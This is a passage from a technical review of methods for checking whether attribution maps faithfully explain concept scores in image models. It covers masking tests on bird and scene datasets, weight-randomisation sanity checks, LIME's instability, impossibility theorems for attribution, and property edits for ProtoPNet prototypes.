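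Even a small, realistic change would not show that the outside pixels produced the original score. Suppose r measures the evidence inside the region and o the brightness outside it, both between 0 and 1, and the score is

c = max(0, r − max(0, 10o − 9))

In a picture with r = 1 and o = 0.3, the inner bracket is zero and the score is 1. Raising o to 1 lowers the score to 0, so the worst-case change is 1. But the outside brightness contributed nothing to the original score, which would also be 1 with o = 0. An attribution map should show what the score depends on in the picture as it is, so it would be wrong to mark the outside just because changing it could change the score. Both the input gradient and integrated gradients from a black baseline correctly give the outside zero attribution.

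If no change outside the region can move the concept score, the pixels outside it cannot have contributed to the score. However, projected gradient descent can miss the change that moves the score most, so finding only small effects does not prove that the outside pixels contributed nothing.

Input gradients can mislead for a related reason. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images by stacking two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a square pattern unrelated to the digit. Their networks identified the digit with 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

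Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures. This makes sense because drawing part of a digit over the pattern could change the score, even though the pattern itself contributes little. They prove that this can happen in a simplified version of the task, where a very wide network has equally large gradients at every position the evidence could occupy. Their results are for class scores, but the argument applies equally to a concept that can appear anywhere in a picture.

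Adversarial training removed the effect in their experiments. It helped little with Raman and colleagues' measure, but the two results are consistent because adversarial training protects against small changes, while the worst-case search can make changes of any size.

### Masks on birds and everyday scenes

For real photographs, Raman and colleagues used CUB and COCO. COCO contains everyday scenes, and they used ten kinds of object from it as concepts. In CUB, they masked a circle around each part with a radius of 30% of the picture's width, except for pixels closer to another part. In COCO, they masked the object's bounding box.

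They also tested newer kinds of bottleneck model. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and a probabilistic model treats that vector as uncertain. A label-free model gets its list of concepts from a language model and needs no human concept labels.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-case change | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
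| Shapes | Seven-layer bottleneck | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Seven-layer bottleneck | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Seven-layer bottleneck | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
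| COCO | Concept embedding | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the shapes, the best model depends on whether we use the worst-case or the masking measure. The ordinary bottleneck has the highest possible worst-case change, but masking an unrelated shape hardly affects its scores. The two newer models have a smaller worst-case change, but masking changes their scores much more. Raman and colleagues recommend the newer models, but the masking results on the shapes give little support for this.

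The own-region result of 0.500 is of limited use because nothing else in the picture reveals what a shape was once a mask hides it. If triangles and squares are equally common, the score of any model that was certain and correct before masking will change by 0.5 on average, whatever score it gives the masked picture. For a less confident model, with scores of 0.88 and 0.12 before masking, the average change would be 0.38, close to the figures for the two newer models.

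On CUB, masking the part a concept names had almost the same effect on the concept's score as masking an unrelated part. This held whether the mask was black or the average colour. Masking the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by about 0.10, about as much as it changed the scores for the belly. Even large masks over the tail barely changed confident predictions of its colour or shape. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer the tail's colour from the rest of the bird, which fits the earlier evidence from species labels.

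However, an own-region change can also be small when the model uses that region but doesn't need it. Like detector A in the yellow-square example, a bird model could use both the tail and the head, with either being enough. Covering everything except the tail would help distinguish this model from one that ignores the tail.

The newer models' tiny changes on CUB are not evidence of good locality either. A score that never responded to anything would have an own-region change of zero, the worst possible result on this test. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* found similar behaviour after blurring the parts instead of blacking them out. In a concept embedding model, blurring the named part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034, which was 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did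 respond to the missing evidence even though its concept scores barely changed.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* reports a weaker version of this test on CUB. Blacking out a concept's box left 87% and 90% of the score in two existing label-free models, and 79% in a model trained to localise its concepts. The test has no control that blacks out a box of equal size elsewhere on the bird, so some of the larger drop in the trained-to-localise model could come from greater sensitivity to any blacked-out region.

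### The mask can change the score too

*Missingness bias* is the error that arises when a model responds to the mask itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of a picture could make convolutional networks choose the wrong class, regardless of which part was masked. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant areas changes the network's answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

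The comparison with an unrelated region is meant to cancel this effect, but it works only if both masks do similar damage. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that removing random square patches hurt accuracy faster than removing the most important segments first, which suggests that a mask's shape matters as well as what it covers. The bird masks differ in shape and size from part to part. Yan and colleagues use control regions of similar size, which makes their comparison fairer.

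More realistic fills reduce the problem but can add new artefacts, and retraining the network on masked pictures changes the model under test. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that masked pictures get the same answer as the originals. For concept scores, this correction could hide some of the dependence being tested, because it is fitted to reproduce the original answer even when the mask has hidden real evidence.

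### Swapping in another real picture

The swap measure avoids strange pictures. Raman and colleagues used it to study how the variety of the training data affects locality. They trained models on 25% to 100% of the combinations of concepts in each dataset. With half of the combinations, the swap change fell to 0.06 for eight shapes and to 0.14 for CUB and COCO. They conclude that varied combinations help a model tell concepts apart. However, removing combinations also removes training pictures, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

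The bigger weakness is that the swap keeps only the concept's label the same. Two birds with yellow beaks can differ in the beak's shade and size, the lighting, and the rest of the photograph. The swap therefore changes pixels both inside and outside the local region, so we can't tell from a change in the score which of them mattered.

With species labels, the measure can favour the wrong model. A network that recognises the species and looks up its concepts would give every picture with the same label the same score. Its swap change would be a perfect 0, even though it never used the named part. A network that uses the leg would give a low score when the leg is out of view and a high one when it is visible. If both photographs are labelled "grey leg", this reasonable difference makes the network's result worse.

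### How the choice of pictures creates shortcuts

Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why limited data can lead models astray. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has s clues to another, such as "if the beak is red, the tail is white". Each clue applies to at least a fraction β of the pictures and is wrong in at most a fraction α of those. They state that some predictor can then use the known concepts alone and have an error of at most

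α + (1 − β)^s

The predictor goes through the clues in order and uses the first that applies. With four clues that each apply to half of the pictures and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound on the predictor's error rate is 0.05 + 0.5⁴, or about 11%. The first term covers mistakes by the clue it uses, and the second covers pictures in which no clue applies.

The proof multiplies the probabilities as if the clues were independent, and the result can fail when they are not. For example, three concepts might always occur together, appear in half of the pictures, and guarantee a white tail there. In the other half, the tail is equally likely to be white or dark. The formula gives a maximum error of 0.5³ = 0.125, but the lowest error possible from those three concepts alone is 0.25. A safe bound is sα plus the fraction of pictures in which no clue applies.

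If nearly all the pictures contain reliable clues to a concept, a model can predict it accurately without using the part of the picture that shows it, and the training labels do little to discourage this. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. It also doesn't explain the worst-case results on the shapes, where one position gives no clues about another.

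### A badly localised map can be faithful

Suppose a model's "white tail" score is 0.9 times the evidence from the head plus 0.1 times the evidence from the tail, and both are fully present. A correct map gives 90% of the attribution to the head and 10% to the tail, so its localisation score is only 0.1. A map that marked only the tail would score 1, but it would be unfaithful because it would hide the model's reliance on the head. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that a map that follows people's annotations instead of the model can get a perfect overlap score.

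The same can happen with medical images. Akter and colleagues note that earlier work on the brain-scan dataset they used had predicted tumour type from parts of the scan outside the tumour. If a classifier uses those parts, a faithful map should mark them, even if a doctor would find that odd.

Raman and colleagues' masking results make it plausible that some misplaced maps from bird models are faithful, but they do not establish this for any particular map, because the tests involved different networks and no maps. For a "leg color" map that highlights the breast, the comparison described earlier for the lampshade would help to show whether the map is faithful. It would mask the leg and, separately, an equal area of the breast. If neither mask has much effect, the next step is to cover both regions at once, since the model may be able to use either.

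## Random weights and repeated runs: tests of the attribution methods

A masking test checks one map of one picture. Researchers can also test the attribution method itself by changing the model and seeing whether the maps change. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would fail this test because it doesn't use the model, yet its outline of a bird can look much like an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) investigated which attribution methods have the same weakness.

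### Replacing the weights with random numbers

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test that replaces the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers and recomputes the attribution map for the same picture. The test then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. The largest network tested was Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Once its weights are random, the network has no learned knowledge of birds, so if its map for a picture of a bird still looks the same, the map cannot be showing what the network learned about them.

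Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals, barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, also barely changed.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible in the maps after many layers had become random. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random.

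This result occurs because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline. For example, if half the pixels in a picture are black (0), half are white (1), and the gradient is pure noise, gradient times input is zero on every black pixel and random on every white one. Two such maps made from unrelated noise have a rank correlation of about 0.86 when computed on absolute values and 0 when signs are kept. Both maps show the shape in the picture, although neither contains any information about a model.

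Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The gradient maps of these networks differed greatly from those of normally trained ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was unrelated to its shuffled label.

All these tests used class scores, so applying the results to concept scores is an inference. It is a fairly safe one for guided backpropagation, because the method passes signals back by the same rule whichever score it starts from.

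### Objections to the test

A map can also be right to stay the same when the network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained one should too, so similar maps could both be right.

They therefore designed tasks in which the network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image pairs two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the class. Guided backpropagation marked just the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a network with random weights. In another task, a shape was added beside a digit, and guided backpropagation marked whichever of the two the network was trained to identify. The evidence consists of example pictures, but it shows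 that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

This objection is weaker for concepts about a small part of an object. A random network hasn't learned to single out a beak, so if its map closely resembles the trained network's map for "yellow beak", we can't explain the resemblance by saying that both maps are right.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test can favour worse methods. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on this measure, although guided backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation test.

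One cause is the way researchers compare maps. A common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, so the factor is also close to zero, which counts as a large change. A program that used the network's weights as the seed for random speckle would therefore do extremely well, since any change in the weights would produce new speckle. Gradient maps are naturally noisy, which gives them an advantage too.

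Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 network and randomised the rest. LRP maps still marked hats, faces and the outline of a fish, and ignored grass and the surface of a lake. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should ignore it before and after randomisation.

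Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and both receive random weights. When the larger one contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left both the class scores and the maps largely the same, as expected of a faithful method.

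Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights affects the map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly treats passing as necessary but not sufficient.

### Attempts to repair it

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs to the random-weights test. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. This reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the pixel noise that averaging removes accounts for only a little of the original gap.

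The other repair randomises the whole network at once and drops the pairwise comparison. It measures the entropy of the map's values, which is low when most values are alike and high when they are spread out:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A random network should produce a less orderly map, so a higher score is better. No attribution method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The score also doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If randomising the weights moved a bright spot from the beak to a branch without changing its brightness, the score would be zero even though the map had changed.

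The result of a weight-randomisation test can depend heavily on how similarity between maps is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and recomputed the maps with a variant of LRP. The rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict for the maps built into an image transformer. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative and their top tenths overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the two-pixel maps (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) rank the pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.92.

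A method's internal calculation can also change more than its map does. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the heatmaps and the routes by which relevance travels back through a network. After randomisation, the routes were about as different as those of two unrelated random networks. But the maps kept some of their structure, with a rank correlation of 0.454 for one form of LRP on an image transformer and 0.341 for another on VGG-16. Users see only the map, so the change in the routes does little to help them.

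Furby and colleagues found similar maps for different bird concepts using LRP on a VGG-16 network. Some of that similarity may therefore come from LRP itself, though LRP has many versions and did well in their tests with playing cards.

### Randomising the weights behind a concept score

For a concept score, randomising weights from the class output downwards can make a correct attribution method appear to fail. If a probe reads layer 10 of a 16-layer network, layers 11 to 16 do not affect its score, so randomising them leaves a correct concept map unchanged. The randomisation has to start with the concept vector and then move down through layer 10 and the layers below it. In a concept bottleneck model, it should start with the part that predicts the concept from the hidden features.

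Several studies have tested attribution maps for quantities other than class scores. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) maps the distance between two hidden representations, and its maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer in the sequence was randomised. *GeoXplain* (2026) explains regional weather forecasts, such as the temperature over part of the North Atlantic, and its maps collapsed once randomisation reached the layers that receive the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) found that integrated gradients did fairly well in another weather model, despite the method's poor reputation. These results make it more plausible that the test works for concept scores, but weather data and photographs are very different inputs.

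*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports the closest test on birds. Its model divides each class score into contributions from parts of the bird. Randomising the stored class prototypes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between old and new contributions fell to zero. This shows that the contributions depend on the prototypes. However, they explain a species score rather than a concept such as "yellow beak", and the test does not show that each contribution is assigned to the right part.

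*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied a related check to concept discovery. It reran CRAFT, which finds concepts by splitting up hidden activations, on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts found for "chain saw" differed drastically from those of the trained network. This supports the claim that the concepts come from training, but it doesn't show whether each concept's map is right.

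### LIME gives different maps on different runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same picture and model can give different results. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, keeping the segments fixed, and compared the runs' rankings of the ten most important segments. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between a typical pair of runs. This is fairly good, but fixing the segments removes one source of variation, and the comparison leaves out the less important segments, whose ranks are probably less stable.

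A concept that needs several segments at once is much harder for LIME. The earlier detector activates only if all eight parts of a shape are present, so only about four of LIME's 1,000 pictures get a score of 1. Each irrelevant segment has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in all four, and if it does, LIME gives it about the same weight as the eight that matter. In a picture with 50 segments, this typically happens to two or three of the 42 irrelevant ones, and to a different set on the next run.

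Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows. For d segments, kernel width ν and a permitted error of ε, their theorem says that a number of masks proportional to

d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) / ε²

is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor and the size of the model's scores. Halving the error takes four times as many masks, and doubling the number of segments takes at least 128 times as many. With the default ν of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Since real runs agree reasonably well after 1,000 masks, the guarantee must be far too pessimistic to tell a user how many masks to draw.

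The theorem covers any bounded score, so it applies to both concept and class probabilities. The measurements of agreement between runs used class scores, and the values could differ for concepts.

Using more masks only brings the result closer to the limit, which can be the same for two very different detectors. The limit is close to integrated gradients only for simple networks. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five segments from each method, measuring overlap as the number of shared segments divided by the number of distinct segments across both lists. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For three large networks it was 0.35 to 0.43, or roughly three shared segments out of five. Chance would give about 0.05.

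### Segments, kernels and grey patches

Moving a segment boundary can change the map even if the sampling is perfect. If a detector's whole shape lies in one segment, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives that segment a weight of 1. If the boundary shifts so that a tiny piece of the shape falls into a second segment, both segments get a weight of about 0.5 when the kernel is wide. For example, a bird's leg could lose half its weight if the software assigned one foot to the branch's segment.

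*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that, on malaria images, LIME's default segmentation marked more irrelevant areas than three alternatives did. A method that makes small, even segments did best, though the paper cautions that other methods may work better on other images. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise and partly hidden objects disturb the segments, and lets users draw their own. This helps with a named part such as a beak, but the user then decides in advance which regions the map can distinguish.

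A narrow kernel makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose a picture has 72 segments and the user lowers the kernel width from 0.25 to 0.05. A mask that keeps 48 segments then gets more than 30,000 times the weight of one that keeps 36. Only about three masks in 1,000 keep 48 or more, so a few masked pictures can determine the whole map. *Green LIME* (2025) says that kernel width and sample size have been widely discussed, and notes that averaging several runs takes a lot of computation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many proposed remedies, including a version of LIME that estimates how many samples a stable result needs.

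Most of LIME's altered pictures also look very different from the original, so the map mainly describes how the model behaves when about half the photograph is missing. This is a particular concern for a probe, because its training doesn't determine how it should score a bird covered in grey patches.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, which fills removed parts of the image with realistic content made by a second network. In the repeated runs of *Inpainting Insights*, agreement was only 0.723 for LIME-G, and 0.852 for LILI, another version with realistic fills. Realistic filling may still be worth the lower agreement, since runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake. But it can also put the concept back into the image, since a network that fills in a missing beak may well draw another yellow one.

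### Questions that integrated gradients cannot answer

Integrated gradients use no random sampling, so with a fixed baseline they give the same map every time. That map still may not be enough to answer a simple question about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the score. It is linear if, when a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, also has both properties.

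An example with one input shows the problem. Let r be the redness of a wing, from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.8. Consider three possible "red wing" scores:

P(r) = r

Q(r) = min(5r/3, 1.6 − r)

S(r) = min(2r, 0.8)

P, Q and S are all 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the actual value. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.8 in each case. Yet making the wing slightly redder raises P, lowers Q and doesn't change S, so a reader can't tell from the 0.8 alone which effect the change will have.

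Conversely, a score can be sensitive to redness even when redness gets an attribution of 0. For example, the score |r − 0.4| is 0.4 both at the baseline and at r = 0.8, so redness gets an attribution of 0, but near r = 0.8 the score rises at the same rate as P.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. Suppose a user applies a rule to an attribution to decide whether raising an input raises or lowers the score. The rule has one worst-case success rate over all models where the score rises, and another over all models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether a score responds to an input at all.

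The theorem has two main conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. A black baseline for an ordinary photograph usually meets this condition.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

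The result describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that integrated gradients are wrong about half of all real networks. If the user knows that the score is linear, the attributions identify its behaviour correctly, but knowing only a limit on how steeply the score can change is not enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, proving that gradients are informative for functions with low gradients and little curvature, but not for differentiable functions in general.

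Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, usually by up to 10% of its range. Predicting the effect of such a change is a hard and rather unusual task, and a map might do better at showing whether a larger feature, such as a whole beak, matters.

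The theorem applies directly to concept scores if its conditions hold, because it does not depend on what the model's output represents. Applying the experimental results to concepts is an inference, because the experiments used networks that predicted things like digits, credit approval and the age of shellfish.

A user can still find out whether a redder wing raises the score by making the wing redder and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such runs will reliably detect whether a score is sensitive to an input, if there is a limit on how steeply the score can change. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach suits testing a few specific changes, such as recolouring the wing or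 covering the leg.

A plain gradient also reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change, since that is what it measures. It gives 1, −1 and 0 for P, Q and S at r = 0.8. But it can't predict what happens if the wing turns blue.

### Random directions and other concepts as a control

Suppose the map for "yellow beak" highlights a bird's head. Before concluding anything about beaks, we should check whether the map for a meaningless direction in the same hidden layer also highlights it. This test is the concept version of randomising the top layer, since it replaces only the concept vector.

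Kim and colleagues used random vectors in this way to check TCAV scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a typical version, with 30 vectors for each concept and further vectors trained to separate one set of random images from another. A concept counts as meaningful only if a statistical test finds that its average TCAV score differs from that of the random vectors, with p < 0.01. The same comparison can be made with maps:

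1. Train the concept vector v and compute its map for a photograph.
2. Make 100 or more random vectors of the same length in the same layer.
3. Compute a map for each with the same method, baseline and settings.
4. Compare one number for each map, such as the share of positive attribution that falls on the beak.

For example, 30% of the positive attribution in the "yellow beak" map might fall on the beak. If at least as much falls there in 20 of 100 random maps, the result is unremarkable, even if the beak covers only 2% of the picture. The usual formula gives a p-value of (20 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.21. Repeating the comparison over many photographs would show whether the concept has a small but consistent advantage.

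There are two reasonable ways to make the random vectors. The simpler is to draw every number from a bell curve. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this, matching the vectors' strength to that of its concept vectors, to check that language models were not just reacting to any large disturbance. The other way is to train vectors on random sets of images. This is a stricter control for probes, because the vectors come from the same training procedure and reflect patterns common in the layer.

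For input gradients, we can calculate the average result for bell-curve vectors without drawing any. If the layer has d values and each vector u has length 1, then

average of (∂(u · h)/∂xᵢ)² = (1/d) Σₖ (∂hₖ/∂xᵢ)²

The right-hand side measures how strongly the whole layer responds to pixel i, regardless of the concept. Its square root gives a typical size for a random gradient. The signed average would be useless as a control because the gradients for u and −u are opposite and cancel.

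In a simple example, a layer has two hidden values and the concept vector is v = (0.71, 0.71). The gradients of the hidden values are (3, 0) at pixel P and (1, 1) at pixel Q. The concept's gradient is therefore 2.12 at P and 1.41 at Q, so an ordinary map highlights P more than Q. But a typical random direction has a gradient of 2.12 at P and only 1.00 at Q. The concept is thus no more sensitive to P than a typical random direction is, but it is 41% more sensitive to Q.

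This does not make the original map wrong, since the concept score does change more at P. The control tests whether a map is specific to the concept, and a faithful map can fail it if the concept depends on the same region as nearly everything else in the layer. Binder and colleagues' results suggest that this will be common, because strongly activated regions tend to dominate regardless of the weights that come after them.

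A second control is to compare the maps for different concepts. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The equivalent for concepts is to compare "yellow beak" with "grey leg" in the same photograph. If both maps differ from the random maps but closely resemble each other, the model may be using a shared cue such as the species. This comparison works best with concepts that concern different parts and don't always occur together in the training data.

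When the two concept maps look alike, masking the beak and the leg in turn can help show why. If masking the beak lowers only the "yellow beak" score and masking the leg lowers only the "grey leg" score, the model distinguishes the two parts and the attribution method fails to show the difference.

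## Bird prototypes: separating colour, shape and texture

A masking test can show that a score depends on a bird's foot, but not whether the foot's colour, outline or texture matters. This is a particular problem for prototypes, which come with a picture but no name. ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), developed by Chen and colleagues, learns ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the head with a score of 6.499 and another matched the wing with 4.392. The network multiplies such scores by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for the species.

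Training pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the bird's own species, and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest hidden patch from a training photograph of that species, so that every prototype has a matching picture. A prototype can respond to any property that sets the species apart. If only one species has red webbed feet, a prototype that responds to red, to webbing or to both meets the training goal equally well.

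For one patch z and one prototype p, the score given earlier is

g = log((d + 1) / (d + e)), where d = Σₖ (zₖ − pₖ)²

The sum runs over the patch's hidden values (128 in the network discussed below), and e is the small constant written earlier as ε. With e = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21, a distance of 0.1 scores 2.40 and a distance of 1 scores 0.69.

To make a heatmap, ProtoPNet computes g for each cell of the 7 × 7 hidden grid, stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of pixels. Each cell contributes a single number, so the heatmap doesn't show why a patch matched. Suppose there were only two hidden values, one for yellowness and one for roundness. A patch that differs from the prototype by 0.3 in yellowness has d = 0.09 and a score of 2.49, and so does a patch that differs by 0.3 in roundness. Their heatmaps are identical, as they were for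 the yellow square. Listing the separate differences wouldn't help much in a real network, because the hidden values have no names and usually mix several properties.

### Five edits to a photograph

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change one property of the photograph and measure how much worse the prototype matches. They use five automatic edits:

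- **Hue:** shift every pixel's colour around the colour wheel.
- **Saturation:** blend the photograph with its greyscale version.
- **Contrast:** blend the photograph with a uniform grey of its average brightness.
- **Shape:** warp the photograph by shifting its pixels along a sine wave, both horizontally and vertically.
- **Texture:** apply a denoising filter, which smooths fine detail and mostly preserves outlines.

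Comparing a strong hue change with a faint warp would be unfair, so Nauta and colleagues adjust the strength of each edit until it shifts the hidden layer by the same average distance, 0.0002, over the training photographs. They chose this value by experiment so that people could clearly see the edits but the network's representations of the edited pictures stayed close to those of the originals.

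The local score of a property, for one prototype and one photograph, is the fall in the match:

local score = g(original) − g(edited)

Both terms use the same patch of the photograph. Suppose a patch starts at a distance of 0.1 from the prototype. A hue change raises the distance to 0.5, and a shape change raises it only to 0.12. With e = 0.0001, the scores are:

| Photograph | Distance d | Score g | Local score |
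|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 2.40 | – |
| Hue changed | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Shape changed | 0.12 | 2.23 | 0.16 |

Hue matters about eight times as much as shape for this match. Because of the logarithm, the local score also depends on how close the original match was. If the hue change had raised the distance from 1.0 to 1.4, the same increase of 0.4, the score would have fallen by only 0.15. Local scores for the same prototype in two photographs are therefore hard to compare unless the original matches were about equally close.

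The global score describes the prototype in general. A plain average over the training photographs would be misleading, because changing the hue of a photograph that doesn't contain the part hardly affects the match. Nauta and colleagues weight each photograph by its original score:

global score = Σ (g × local score) / Σ g

For example, one photograph might have g = 2.4 and a local score of 1.30, while another lacks the part and has g = 0.1 and a local score of 0. The plain average is 0.65 and the weighted average is 1.25. The weighting may work less well across the whole training set, where photographs without the part outnumber those with it. If 30 photographs contain the part and have g = 3, and the other 5,964 have g = 0.1, the 30 get only 13% of the total weight.

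### How this differs from LIME

LIME switches off many segments at once, so it has to fit a linear formula to separate their effects. Nauta and colleagues change one property at a time and find its effect by subtraction, so they don't need to fit a model. If the edits are fixed, random sampling also can't make their results vary between runs.

Their method runs the network six times, once on the original photograph and once on each of five edited copies, while LIME defaults to 1,000 runs. These six runs give local scores for all 2,000 prototypes, because each run computes the match for every prototype. Global scores require six runs for each of the 5,994 training photographs, or about 36,000 in total.

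The method is closest to occlusion, but it alters a property instead of covering a region. It can therefore miss a property for the same reason that occlusion can miss a region. For detector A in the yellow-square example, both local scores would be zero.

### Red feet and a striped face

Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on CUB that named the species correctly 78.3% of the time, slightly below the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same design. Most global scores were positive, as expected if the edits usually make a match worse. Saturation and contrast had only moderate effects, while the scores for hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes.

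The most useful results concern prototypes that a person would probably misread. One prototype, whose picture showed red webbed feet, had a high global score for hue and a low one for shape, although the picture suggests that it represents the shape of the feet. The photographs of other species that matched it best also had red feet, which supports the idea that redness mattered more than webbing.

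Another prototype appeared to show a red eye, but its hue score was fairly low. Its best matches among other species included birds with black eyes, and they shared the prototype's pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. A third prototype, from the spotted catbird, a green bird, matched a patch of a different colour. According to the local scores, the match was due to texture, contrast and shape, which fits the bird's dotted plumage.

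The matches from other species are the best evidence in the study because they are unedited photographs. However, there are only a few, and birds with red feet may share other features. Recolouring only the feet in a larger set of photographs would be a more direct test.

The global score can also be wrong for an individual photograph. For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but some test photographs matched the prototype mainly because of hue, texture or contrast. The local scores are therefore better for understanding a particular prediction.

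### Weaknesses in the edits and the statistics

The edits don't isolate properties perfectly. Denoising can soften the edge of a beak as well as the pattern of the feathers, so a high "texture" score may partly reflect shape. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave interactions between properties to future work. The falls in score from separate edits don't add up, even when the increases in distance do. In the example above, if the hue and shape edits together raised the distance to 0.52, the score would fall by 1.32, less than 1.46, the sum of the two separate falls.

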